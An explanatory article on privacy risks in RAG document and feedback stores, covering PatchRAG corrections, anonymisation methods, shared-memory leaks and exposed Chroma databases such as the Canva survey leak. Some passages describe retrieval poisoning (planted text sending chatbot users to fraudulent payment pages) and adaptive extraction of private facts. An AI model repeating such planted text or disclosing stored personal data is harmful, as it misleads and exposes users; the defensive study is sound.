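# Privacy and data protection in the feedback and document stores of retrieval-augmented generation

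## What a retrieval system stores and whose data it holds

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store for text relevant to a question and gives both the question and the text to a language model, which draws on them to answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), using Wikipedia as the store. Organisations now use it to get answers from material outside a model's training data, such as internal manuals, case files or customer records, and can change that material without retraining the model.

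Besides documents, many deployed systems store questions and answers, user ratings, and, in some designs, experts' corrections for use in later answers. Much of this is personal data, which EU law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It can leak through the system's answers, a database left open to the internet, the numerical form in which the system indexes text, or copies that remain after a deletion request.

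### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each document into short passages called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. OpenAI's search service, according to its developer guide *Retrieval*, uses chunks of 800 tokens by default (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each chunk shares 400 tokens with its neighbour. With those settings, the service stores nearly every passage of a long file twice.

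Large chunks bury the central point of a passage, while small ones break up its meaning (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Chunk size also affects privacy, because the system sends whole chunks to the model. A question about one employee can also retrieve the next paragraph of the file, which may concern somebody else.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. OpenAI's older file search tool used 256 numbers per chunk by default. A vector database stores these lists, also called vectors, and finds the ones closest to a query. According to the *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) by the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities,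 the database can store either the chunk or a link to it alongside each vector.

When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector, and a component called the retriever compares that vector with the stored ones. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

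cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, the first for illness and the second for annual leave. An employee asks a personnel assistant whether leave carries over after chemotherapy, and the question is embedded as (3, 4). A case note about a colleague who kept some leave after an operation is embedded as (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. A first-aid notice at (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.6. The case note therefore ranks first, and the system passes part of the colleague's medical history to the model.

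Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and nobody can interpret any one of them alone. Embeddings capture more than shared words. In an example from OpenAI, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% against a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, though they share no words. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares far more words with the question but scores 28%.

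The retriever passes on the k highest-scoring chunks, known as the top-k. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with 5 or 10, while OpenAI's service returns up to 10 results by default and 50 at most. Many systems first retrieve a longer list, then use a second model, a reranker, to choose the final k. Because top-k is a ranking, a mediocre match gets through when the store holds nothing better, unless the operator sets a minimum score. Similarity also doesn't depend on who is asking, so the operator has to add a filter if some users aren't allowed to see some files.

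Finally, the system combines the question, the retrieved chunks and any standing instructions into a prompt, from which the model generates its answer. The system builds a new prompt for every question, while the model itself stays the same.

### Logs, ratings and corrections

The pipeline described so far needs source files, chunks and vectors. Once people use the system, it also stores conversation logs, which hold questions and answers, and often a cache of answers to reuse when a question is repeated. It also stores ratings and corrections, which operators handle in quite different ways.

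Some feedback is used mainly for quality statistics. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons switched on by default and shows the aggregated results on an analytics page. According to a separate Microsoft guide, comments that users add to explain a rating go into the conversation transcripts, so the feedback data includes free text about particular exchanges as well as totals.

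When someone rates an answer from the AI assistant Claude, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. The company separates the conversation from the user's ID before using it, and may use it for analysis, research, studying user behaviour and training models. Separating the ID does not remove a name or diagnosis that the user typed into the conversation.

A feedback store holds past questions, answers, ratings or corrections, which the system can later retrieve and place in another user's prompt. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called PatchRAG. It saves each correction as the original question, the corrected answer and the supporting evidence, and retrieves the saved items that best match a new question. A correction can therefore affect the next answer, whereas with retraining it has no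 effect until the next training run ends.

Retraining and PatchRAG also differ in their privacy consequences. Retraining leaves a diffuse trace of the correction in the model's parameters, while PatchRAG keeps the correction as text and will insert it word for word into the prompt when a question is similar enough. An operator can make old feedback retrievable without collecting anything new, by embedding and indexing a log of comments that users wrote for a quality team.

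### Whose data the stores hold

The documents describe people who may never have used the system or heard of it, such as patients, customers or parties to a legal case. Sometimes the operator includes their data deliberately, as in the scenario the German authorities analyse, where the assistant is meant to retrieve personal data. In other cases the data are included by accident. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a review of privacy research on RAG by Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), gives the example of staff who leave names, addresses or case details in files without realising that a RAG system will later index them.

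Users disclose things about themselves in their questions. The employee in the example above revealed a cancer treatment when asking about annual leave, so a log of that question is health data regardless of the answer.

Retrieval systems also hold data about experts and other staff, because their feedback documents their own work. Microsoft (2024) describes what its Dynamics 365 Customer Service software stores when support workers consult the AI assistant Copilot. The record includes their conversations with the assistant, actions such as copying a summary or using a suggested reply, their ratings, and their verbatim comments. Each interaction has its own ID, and the employer can download the transcripts. Someone could use this record to evaluate the worker as well as the assistant. Written corrections reveal more than ratings because they show what the expert believed the right answer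 was, even when the expert was wrong.

One entry can contain data about all of these people. If a personnel officer corrects the answer about leave and chemotherapy, the saved entry may contain the employee's question, the officer's judgement and, as supporting evidence, the colleague's case note. A request from any one of them to see or delete the entry then also affects text about the other two.

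### Five points where data can leak

Bodea and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and sorted leaks by the point in the pipeline at which they arise:

- **Dataset leakage** exposes the source files, for instance through an unprotected shared drive or because too many employees have access.
- **Vector database leakage** exposes the index. Weak authentication can let an outsider read it, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct text from the embeddings alone.
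- **Retrieved chunk leakage** occurs when the search pulls a confidential passage into the material for an answer.
- **Answer leakage** covers private information in the output, and also the copies of that output in logs, conversation histories and caches.
- **Prompt leakage** concerns what users type. A stored question can surface later in the same session or in somebody else's.

The review found no paper on vector databases that mentioned protecting the original text the vectors correspond to. This gap matters because an intruder who finds the text chunks stored beside the embeddings does not need to reconstruct the text from the embeddings.

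The five points do not include a separate one for ratings or corrections, but their contents show where they belong.

| Store | People whose data it mainly holds | Leak points |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | People described in the documents | Dataset |
| Chunks | People described in the documents | Vector database, retrieved chunk |
| Vectors | People described in the documents | Vector database |
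| Conversation logs | Users, and people named in answers | Prompt, answer |
| Cached answers | People named in answers | Answer |
| Ratings and comments | Users, and staff who rate answers | Prompt, answer |
| Corrections retrieved at answer time | Experts, users, and people named in the evidence | Vector database, retrieved chunk, prompt, answer |

Retrievable corrections involve more of these points than any other store. They begin as a user's prompt and a model's answer, which an operator then indexes like documents. A protection that covers only the document collection or only the logs will miss them.

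The research behind this map is recent and focuses more on documents. Of the 72 papers, 51 date from 2024 and only three from 2023, and the last search was in July 2025. Bodea and colleagues modelled a simple pipeline and excluded advanced designs. They found very few tests on live systems and gave low scores to most of the protections they rated for maturity.

### How a store differs from training data

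A language model also holds information from its training data, but this is spread across its parameters, while an external store keeps its contents as separate, readable entries. Those entries can be replaced without changing the model. Lewis and colleagues tested this using 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same system who held each office, using a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% in one pairing and 4% in the other.

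An operator can look up an entry about a person in a retrieval system's document store, correct it, delete it, or restrict it to staff in a certain role. The Datenschutzkonferenz contrasts this with the language model, where nobody can control which users have access to which facts. Rights of access, correction and erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are therefore easier to honour in the store than in the model.

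However, deleting an entry does not change what the model learned in training. On one set of test questions, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, so those answers must have come from its parameters. OpenAI also warns that search results may include text from a removed file for a short period after deletion.

Operators can also inspect stored data more easily than the people it concerns. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited the memories of commercial AI agents, which are records of past interactions that the agents use in later tasks. The part that users could see contained on average 20% less information than the agents had stored, so a user who checks it may miss data they would object to.

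Entries in a retrieval store are readable text, which makes them easy to delete but also easy to copy. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that retrieved text goes into the prompt intact, so the model can repeat it word for word even if the document never appeared in any training data. The paper tested a filter against exact copying that looks for runs of eight consecutive tokens (words or word pieces) shared with the source. The filter eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens, but a paraphrase can still disclose private facts, such as the diagnosis in a medical record. With the filter in place, an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system built on the language model Qwen3-8B.

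## PatchRAG: corrections stored and reused in later answers

PatchRAG, the feedback store that Bang and colleagues introduced, scores every saved correction whenever a new question comes in. Write q for the new question, q_i for the question in the i-th stored correction, and c_i for the evidence saved with it. The score is

S_i(q) = λ · sim(q, q_i) + (1 − λ) · sim(q, c_i)

where sim is the cosine similarity between embeddings and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Bang and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their main experiments. The first term finds corrections to questions like the new one, even if the evidence is worded quite differently. The second favours corrections whose evidence is close to the new question. The corrected answer plays no part in the score.

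PatchRAG puts the highest-scoring corrections into the prompt as examples. Its template has room for five earlier questions with their answers, followed by context passages and then the new question.

### One patient's details in a colleague's prompt

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant on this design. A clinician asks what dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, Maria Keller should take for her irregular heartbeat, and the assistant suggests the standard dose. The clinician writes in a correction that the dose should be halved because Mrs Keller is 84 and weighs 52 kg, and attaches a paragraph from her clinic letter as evidence.

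A week later a colleague asks about apixaban for a frail man of 86. The new question has a similarity of 0.82 to the stored question and 0.40 to the clinic letter, so the correction scores

0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61

Another stored correction, about stopping apixaban before surgery, has similarities of 0.50 and 0.58 and scores 0.54. Mrs Keller's correction ranks first because the two clinicians asked similar questions. If the system had compared the question with the evidence alone, as ordinary document retrieval does, the surgery correction would have ranked first, with a similarity of 0.58 against 0.40 for Mrs Keller's.

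The colleague gets a useful correction, and the model gets the name, age, weight and heart condition of a patient the colleague did not ask about. Her details now sit in all of these places:

| Place | What it holds about Mrs Keller |
|---|---|
| First clinician's conversation log | The question, the wrong answer and the correction |
| Stored question | Her name, drug and heart condition |
| Stored answer | Her name, age, weight and new dose |
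| Stored evidence | A paragraph copied from her clinic letter |
| Embeddings | Numerical versions of the question and the evidence |
| Colleague's prompt | The stored question and answer, possibly with the letter |
| Colleague's answer | Whatever the model repeats |
| Colleague's conversation log and any cache | The answer, and the prompt if the system logs prompts |

The original letter also remains in the document store, with its own chunks and vectors. If the hospital later amends the letter, the copy inside the correction stays as it was.

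Like document chunks, corrections can reach the prompt without being relevant. In one failure case described by Bang and colleagues, the question was what people practise in a dojo, and one of the five stored pairs that PatchRAG retrieved was about when a karate association ratified a named man's black belt. This was harmless because the text came from a public source, but in a hospital, irrelevant pairs could put other patients' information in the prompt.

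### Why operators want such a store

Bang and colleagues tested PatchRAG on three public sets of general-knowledge questions. Its average score rose from 52.6 to 62.3 after expert feedback, with no retraining. The average score for a method that retrains the model on the same feedback rose from 52.5 to 57.3.

GPT-4 simulated the experts by paraphrasing each test question and answering the paraphrase from the relevant evidence. Each result was stored as a correction, so every test question had a closely matching correction in the store. The gain of 9.7 points therefore shows the benefit of a correction when a matching one exists, but a real store would often have no match.

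Databricks reports large gains from similar designs. Its *Memory scaling for AI agents* describes an assistant that answers business questions by querying company data. Researchers gave the assistant past user conversations that another model had filtered for helpfulness. After 62 records, its score had risen from 2.5% to over 50%, compared with 33.0% for an assistant using instructions written by experts. In a separate case study of a document assistant, 32 pieces of written expert feedback more than quadrupled answer quality over systems that did not learn from feedback. Databricks is reporting on its own products, but the figures explain the appeal of these designs, since a few dozen existing records can replace a good deal of manual work.

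### What removing content might cost

An operator who wants to strip personal details from corrections needs to know how much less useful the corrections become. Bang and colleagues ran relevant tests, though they designed them to study poor feedback. They kept the automatically retrieved evidence and varied the answer field. The scores below are for Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries.

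| Answer field in the stored correction | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 49.2 |
| Wrong in 25% of corrections | 48.7 |
| Wrong in 50% | 44.1 |
| Wrong in 75% | 37.2 |
| Answer only implied in a long explanation | 34.7 |
| Blank | 33.2 |

With blank answers, the system scored below the 36.2 it got before receiving any expert feedback. It also scored lower than before feedback on one of the other two question sets.

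These tests blanked whole fields rather than redacting names. A blank field removes the whole correction, while redaction would remove Mrs Keller's name and leave "halve the dose". The colleague doesn't need her name, so removing it should lower performance by far less than 16 points, though how much less is unknown. Deleting a name from the answer field cannot change which corrections the system retrieves, because the retrieval score doesn't use that field. Deleting it from the question or the evidence changes their embeddings and therefore the ranking.

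Another experiment suggests a protection that would reduce performance less. On Natural Questions, a standard system scored 28.7. Using the PatchRAG formula to choose what to retrieve raised the score to 45.6, and adding the old questions and answers to the prompt raised it to 49.8, so most of the improvement came from better retrieval. An operator might use old questions only as search keys and never show them to the model, which would lower scores by about four to six points across the three datasets. This would not protect a clinic letter retrieved as evidence, because the evidence would still be in the prompt.

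Bang and colleagues warn that stored feedback may contain sensitive or private information, and say that operators should handle it appropriately and comply with data protection rules. They do not specify what to remove from a correction, who may retrieve it or how long to keep it. They also did not measure whether answers disclosed stored text.

### Deciding what to write down

Much feedback never needs to enter a retrievable store. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) describes two assistants in commercial use that turn customer feedback into stored facts. A language model first checks whether each piece of feedback contains enough concrete information for a reusable factual statement. In a sample of 5,000 items, 42.3% of the feedback on the chat assistant passed, as did 21.5% of the feedback on the assistant that reads support tickets. The filter's decisions matched human labels 96.7% of the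 time on a separate set. The filter keeps more than half of the feedback out of the store, although it wasn't built for privacy and a reusable fact can still name somebody.

Automatic capture also changes who makes this decision. A clinician who submits a correction at least knows that the system will keep something, whereas ChatGPT usually saves information without being told to. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory of its users and found that only 4.64% followed a direct command. The system extracted the rest from conversation on its own.

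When an operator keeps feedback, separate fields for the drug, the condition that triggers the change and the corrected dose leave less room for the whole story of Mrs Keller than a free-text box does. They may also work better, since answers buried in a long explanation scored 34.7 in the PatchRAG tests, against 49.2 for explicit ones. The fields are only a partial safeguard because a clinician can still type a name into any of them.

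A system should remove names before embedding text, because an embedding made from the original text still reflects a name after someone deletes it from the text, and must then be recomputed. Simple masking removes even the information that a person, an address or an illness was mentioned. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces private details with labelled placeholders such as EMAIL_1. A small model on the user's device finds the details, and the device keeps the table that links placeholders to real values. The cloud service stores and searches only the placeholder version, and the device puts the real values back into the reply. Across several memory systems, this reduced usefulness by no more than 1.6%.

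MemPrivacy is meant for one person's memory, but its split would suit a shared store of corrections. The colleague's device would have no table entry for Mrs Keller, so the colleague would see the dosing advice with a placeholder in place of her name. The settings need care, though, because users can choose to mask only the more sensitive levels. Names and contact details are in a lower level than medical data, so a hospital that chose this option would hide the diagnosis but leave the name visible.

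The SP-Mem system keeps exact private values in a protected store on the service's side. It writes a cleaned version into searchable memory, for instance by replacing names, turning numbers into ranges or generalizing details. It releases an exact value only if the task requires it and the user agrees. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested it on synthetic users in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*. In tasks that needed only a user's preferences, exact private values appeared in 16.00% of responses when the model saw the full history, and in 0.33% with SP-Mem.

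The detector found 99.2% of private values, so about 8 in every 1,000 entered searchable memory. The leak measure also counts only exact values. "A woman in her eighties, 50 to 55 kg, seen at the Tuesday heart clinic" would not count as a leak, but could still identify Mrs Keller to anyone who works there. Ranges can also make a correction useless. If the dosing rule changes at 60 kg, a range of 55 to 65 kg doesn't show which dose applies. In SP-Mem, users consent to the use of their own data, but in the hospital's shared store the colleague would be consenting to the use of Mrs Keller's.

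### The general rule and the case behind it

The clinician's correction contains a general rule to halve the dose for patients aged 80 or over who weigh 60 kg or less. The operator could store only that rule, with the drug's official prescribing information as evidence instead of the clinic letter. The entry would then contain nothing about Mrs Keller, and it would help with more patients.

Some systems already separate rules from cases. MemAlign, which Databricks used in the experiment with 62 records, distils feedback into general guidelines and also keeps selected examples. MLflow, describing MemAlign's use with models that grade other models' output, says these examples are mainly edge cases that are hard to generalise from. Keeping them makes sense for accuracy but raises a privacy concern, because unusual cases are often the easiest to trace to a person. ShareMem similarly separates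 experience that other users can reuse from one user's preferences. Even so, its developers write in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) that real deployments should have appropriate consent and safeguards against unintended sharing.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how condensing chat histories affects leakage. They planted secret codes in the histories, stored either the raw messages or only the key personal facts, and then tried to make the assistant reveal the codes. With Gemma 3 12B, storing only the key facts reduced the share of codes recovered from 73% to 29%, and reduced correct answers to questions that depended on the user's history from 57% to 52%. The results with GPT-4o-mini were almost the same.

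However, the secrets were random strings like "XQ7-VIOLET-3829". A summariser is more likely to drop a meaningless code than a key fact such as a diagnosis, so the 60% reduction probably overstates the protection for medical details. Condensing also creates another copy, which has to be included in any later deletion.

A rule that contains no names can still reveal sensitive information. Databricks warns that "abstraction does not remove sensitivity" and gives the example of a stored tip about which tables to combine for a certain company. The choice of tables could reveal a confidential interest in buying that company, even though the tip sounds technical. Databricks concludes that access restrictions on the original material must also apply to anything the system derives from it.

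### Who can retrieve an entry

An entry's scope is the group of users, or the kind of task, for which it is valid. In the hospital, the dosing rule could be open to all clinicians and the case limited to the team treating Mrs Keller. PatchRAG doesn't filter entries by scope, so the operator would have to add that filter.

Storing entries without a scope causes errors as well as disclosures. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that share one memory among many users, including one that queries clinical databases. In one case, a user asked for a count of patients "last year" and explained that this meant the past 12 months. The assistant saved the exchange, applied the same reading to a later user who meant the calendar year, and gave a wrong answer. Such entries changed later users' results in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers chose entries and tasks that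 were likely to clash, so the rates show how readily an assistant reuses a stored entry but are little evidence of how often this happens in an ordinary office.

They then had a model rewrite each entry before storage, removing whatever applied only to the original user. In a simulated Slack workspace, where the memory held only conversation, the rate of wrong reuse fell from 57% to 6%. On the two clinical databases it fell much less, from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The rewriting cleaned the text but left the saved program code, which still contained the first user's choices. The experiment measured wrong reuse, not privacy, but a correction could fail in the same way if the operator cleans the question and answer but not the attached letter.

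Yang and colleagues suggest labelling each entry with the user, task and scope it came from. A label only helps if every route to the data enforces it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service whose entries carried scope labels. An agent with a low trust level could still fetch another group's entry by asking for its ID, because that route checked only whether the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. The developers fixed the fault on May 31, 2026, and all 36 further attempts failed.

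*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study with synthetic users in which a shared search returned other people's entries. Using separate stores, filtering by owner, or checking the retrieved text each prevented this. Dividing one user's memories by subject can also help. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, fixed divisions reduced leaks into unrelated topics in six of seven models, and divisions that adapted to the content reduced them in all seven. However, *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for shared memory, found that retrieval-based systems still leaked unauthorised or deleted information.

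### Expiry and review

An expiry date limits how long a patient's details stay retrievable and also removes outdated advice. Databricks describes assistants that keep querying tables someone has since renamed or deleted. It recommends rechecking stored entries periodically but gives no figures for the effect. The PatchRAG tests hint at it, since the score on Natural Questions fell from 49.2 to 43.9 when the store held both a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. An old dosing rule left beside its replacement would create the same conflict. The rule and the patient's case can have different expiry dates, because the rule stays useful until the guidance changes, while the case may be needed only until someone has checked the rule.

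If corrections are reviewed before reuse, a person can catch what the filters missed. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system in which a human expert and a language model both check the support worker's feedback and flag conflicts. That feedback goes into training, where a delay matters little. In PatchRAG, a delay undermines the main selling point, that a correction works at once. While Mrs Keller's correction waits for a reviewer, the assistant may keep recommending the standard dose to patients who should have half. A hospital could reduce that risk by applying a new correction immediately for the clinician who wrote it and warning everyone else who asks about the drug that a correction is under review, without showing them the entry.

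## The Canva Creators leak: survey feedback in an open vector database

Scope filters and expiry dates only help when people reach a store through the assistant. In spring 2025, the security company UpGuard found a vector database that anyone on the internet could read directly. It included survey feedback from Canva Creators, who contribute content to the design platform Canva. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) calls this the first reported leak from Chroma, an open-source vector database that many chatbot developers use.

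### What the database held

The database belonged to My Jedai, a Russian company with fewer than 15 employees, and ran on a server with an Estonian IP address. My Jedai's customers can build their own chatbots without technical skill by uploading files or linking to web pages. The database held 341 collections, Chroma's term for groups of documents, and each could guide a different chatbot. Many contained only public text, including a mystical doctrine involving elves and relationship advice copied from WikiHow and Marie Claire.

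Most of the text was in Russian, and random samples showed nothing alarming. UpGuard then searched for "gmail.com", a quick test for personal data, and found a collection with 13 megabytes of survey responses, almost all in English. Each response began with the creator's email address and country or region, followed by answers to 51 questions about their work and their satisfaction with royalties, the product and the creator community. UpGuard counted 571 different addresses and matched some of them to real creators to check that the data was genuine. The surveys seemed to date from around May 2024.

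UpGuard's main worry was phishing. The creators had already shown they would fill in a form from Canva, and a fraudster could use their answers to tailor an offer to each of them. Canva also faced a commercial risk, since a competitor could read what creators disliked about the programme and write to them.

### How the survey got there

UpGuard notified My Jedai on May 1, 2025. The company replied the next day that it had secured the database, and UpGuard confirmed that it could no longer get in.

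Nobody has explained publicly how the survey reached My Jedai. Canva told the news site Hackread that a file with the addresses and responses "was uploaded to a third-party website" (Waqas, *Limited Canva Creator Data Exposed Via AI Chatbot Database*). The statement does not specify whether the uploader was an employee, a contractor or somebody else. UpGuard's best guess is that a My Jedai user wanted a chatbot to summarise the results. Retrieval is poorly suited to summarising a survey, because with a top-k of 10, a chatbot asked what creators think of royalties would draw on at most ten chunks of the responses from 571 people.

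Canva said the leak did not involve Canva accounts or platform data, that it had contacted the affected creators, and that it was notifying regulators where required. It also said site logs showed no access by others. This is only partly reassuring, because Canva's statement doesn't give the period the logs cover and UpGuard doesn't say how long the database had been open. Given the age of the surveys, the database could have been open for about a year.

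Canva added that the researcher had used specialist tools and that popular search engines had not indexed the data. This is weak protection, because search engines such as Shodan list internet-connected servers instead of web pages, and those servers include Chroma databases.

Several parties had a part in the leak. Canva collected the answers, an unknown person uploaded them, and My Jedai left its server open. Chroma's developers had made a login optional. EU law would assign different duties to a controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, and a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf. Who held which role depends partly on who uploaded the answers.

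### How common open databases are

UpGuard (2025) found My Jedai's database during a survey in April 2025 that identified 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet. It used ordinary Chroma commands to request a list of each database's collections and then their contents. About a third, 406, returned some data. The others returned a login error or were empty. An empty database can also lack a login, so more than 406 databases may have lacked one.

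Most of the 406 open Chroma databases contained little beyond developers' first experiments. Some appeared to supply live chatbots, including several with details of apartments and hotels in and around India, but hot
el amenities are meant to be public. UpGuard named the Canva data as the most notable find. The survey shows that open Chroma databases were common in April 2025 but serious leaks among them were rare. However, one careless supplier can expose many clients, and the database with the most collections had 4,315.

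Other vector databases have the same problem. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports that its scans also cover Qdrant, Weaviate, Milvus and similar products, and that anyone could search documents about uranium mining. In September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (network addresses where AI software accepts requests). *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% had a login at the web level. That count covers AI software in general, and UpGuard's survey shows that a reachable server often has nothing worth taking.

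### No login by default

Chroma did not require a login unless the operator switched one on. The user guide *Chroma-native Auth (Legacy)*, in the Chroma Cookbook, confirms this and strongly recommends a login for any public-facing server. Elasticsearch, an older search database, started with the same default because its developers thought the web application in front of the database should handle logins. According to UpGuard, they later changed the default because leaks were so frequent.

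With version 1.0.0, in March 2025, Chroma rewrote much of its software in the programming language Rust and removed the built-in login methods. According to the Cookbook, the old settings do not secure versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.10, so someone who upgraded and kept them could believe that an open database was protected. On those versions, operators have to put a separate server, called a proxy, in front of the database to check each visitor's credentials before passing the request on.

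An open Chroma database also lets strangers change what it contains. UpGuard built a demonstration in which an attacker uploads misleading documents, deletes correct ones and replaces others with text that sends users to a site the attacker controls. The retriever ranks text by similarity no matter who wrote it, so the chatbot would repeat the planted text as if the operator had approved it. Write access can therefore expose people whose data were never in the database, such as a hotel guest who asks how to pay and could be sent to a fraudulent page that collects card details.

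Access control needs particular care in feedback stores because they have to accept new text. An operator can make a collection of manuals read-only for everyone except a few editors, but a store like PatchRAG has to take corrections from experts as they work. The operator must let those experts write to the store but not guests or anonymous visitors.

### Support conversations loaded to improve a bot

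The Canva survey was an odd thing to put in a chatbot's database. Customer-support conversations are an obvious choice because they contain real questions with working answers, and UpGuard found them in three places.

My Jedai's database contained chat messages from Russian technology companies, with users' names and the time of each message. Besides useful answers, the messages included links to development environments and to Google Drive files that anyone with the link could open, as well as discussions of weaknesses in the companies' systems. UpGuard points out that a person who compiles a list of common questions by hand leaves such things out, often without thinking about it. A company that feeds its raw chats into the database skips this editing.

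In the April survey, UpGuard also found a server that seemed to belong to a search-optimisation service for online shops. The owner had loaded customer-support chats onto it, apparently so that its bot could learn from earlier cases. UpGuard did not report finding sensitive data in the chats, but warned that the bot could show any such data to later customers.

The most serious ticket leak came from a chatbot built with LlamaIndex, open-source software for connecting a model to an organisation's data. UpGuard (2025) found that the bot had no login and held a file of about 10,000 lines from the support tickets of a French company that makes HR software. When someone typed "hello", the bot returned the entire file for download. The file had around 175 email addresses from about 90 companies, and every message UpGuard reviewed included people's names. In one message, an employee complained that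 the software had counted a full day off as three hours of leave and taken the other five from their excess hours. The leak happened because whoever set up the bot had left it open. The LlamaIndex company did not cause it, and UpGuard does not regard it as a flaw in the software.

Closing this leak took much longer than closing My Jedai's. UpGuard emailed the French company on May 16, 2025, then wrote to its chief executive and other managers on LinkedIn. When nobody responded, it contacted the French data protection authority, CNIL, on May 20 and again on May 27. On May 29 it wrote to an address from the leaked file. The data was offline by June 2, 17 days after the first email.

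The Canva database was open, whereas here the chatbot disclosed the file. Requiring a login only for the database would not have helped, because the bot has to read the database to answer and would still have disclosed the file to any visitor.

### A server flaw that a login could not stop

On May 18, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a flaw in Chroma (CVE-2026-45829) that lets an outsider take over a server without logging in. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, explains that the affected server checks credentials too late to stop the attack. The intruder can then read all the data on the server's disk, along with the keys and other secrets the server uses, which may give access to other systems.

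The official vulnerability record, reproduced by Glexia (2026), rates the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an entry the day after disclosure, which noted that a working demonstration existed and listed no attacks in progress.

Tonglet searched for Chroma servers exposed to the internet and found that 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, the versions that have the vulnerable feature. The share that an attacker could take over is lower, perhaps much lower, because the flaw affects only Chroma's Python server, and Chroma's ready-made Docker packages have used the newer Rust server since version 1.0.0. Tonglet does not report how many of the exposed servers ran each one.

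HiddenLayer's timeline lists four attempts to contact Chroma between February 17 and April 16, 2026, and no reply. Public records show no fix since then. The latest version listed on pepy.tech's *chromadb* page, 1.5.9, came out on May 5, before the disclosure. The flaw's June 29 entry in OSV's *Vulnerability Database* still reads "No fix available". On September 10, OSV added a related Chroma flaw, which an attacker can exploit only with a login that has certain permissions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version and gives no fixed version.

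Until a fix appears, Tonglet recommends using the Rust server or allowing only trusted machines to connect to the Python one. But the Rust rewrite also dropped built-in logins, so an operator who switches to it without otherwise restricting access could end up with a database as open as My Jedai's.

In June 2026 HiddenLayer disclosed another flaw that matters to suppliers who keep several clients' data on one Chroma server. According to its *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026), an older set of commands, which operators cannot turn off, ignores the boundaries between clients. An attacker needs a valid login to exploit the flaw, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*. A supplier that gives clients their own Chroma logins therefore cannot rely on Chroma to keep them out of each other's collections, and a separate server for each client would be safer.

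### Which controls would have helped

UpGuard says any database should be kept off the public internet, require a strong login, and store no more sensitive data than its purpose needs. Data leaks only if all three controls fail. Companies whose data passes through suppliers also need an inventory of who holds it. The table applies these controls to the three main cases, with removing email addresses as the simplest way to store less sensitive data.

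| Control | Canva survey | French support tickets | Chroma server flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Stops the leak | Stops it if placed on the chatbot | Does not help on the affected server |
| Private network | Stops the leak | Stops it if only staff need the bot | Keeps outside attackers away |
| Supplier inventory | Helps only if Canva knew about My Jedai | Lets clients ask where their tickets go | Shows clients which suppliers use Chroma |
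| Removing email addresses | Removes the direct means of contact | Leaves the names | Leaves less for an intruder to find |

A private network protects against the widest range of threats. Only My Jedai's chatbots needed to reach the database, since the public used the chatbots, so the company could have blocked all other connections to it without customers noticing. A private network would also shield a vulnerable Python server from outsiders while its operator waits for a fix, but it would not stop a public chatbot from revealing its own files.

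Inventories are weaker because they list only the suppliers a company knows about. If one employee uploaded the survey to try out a chatbot, My Jedai would not have been on Canva's list. In that case, Canva would have needed to limit who could export responses with addresses attached, or to give staff an approved tool for the same task. Even known suppliers can be hard to trace from the outside. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024) describes an open storage folder at WotNot, which builds chatbots for other businesses. The folder contained identity documents, CVs and medical records that people had given to those businesses, and these people may never have heard of WotNot.

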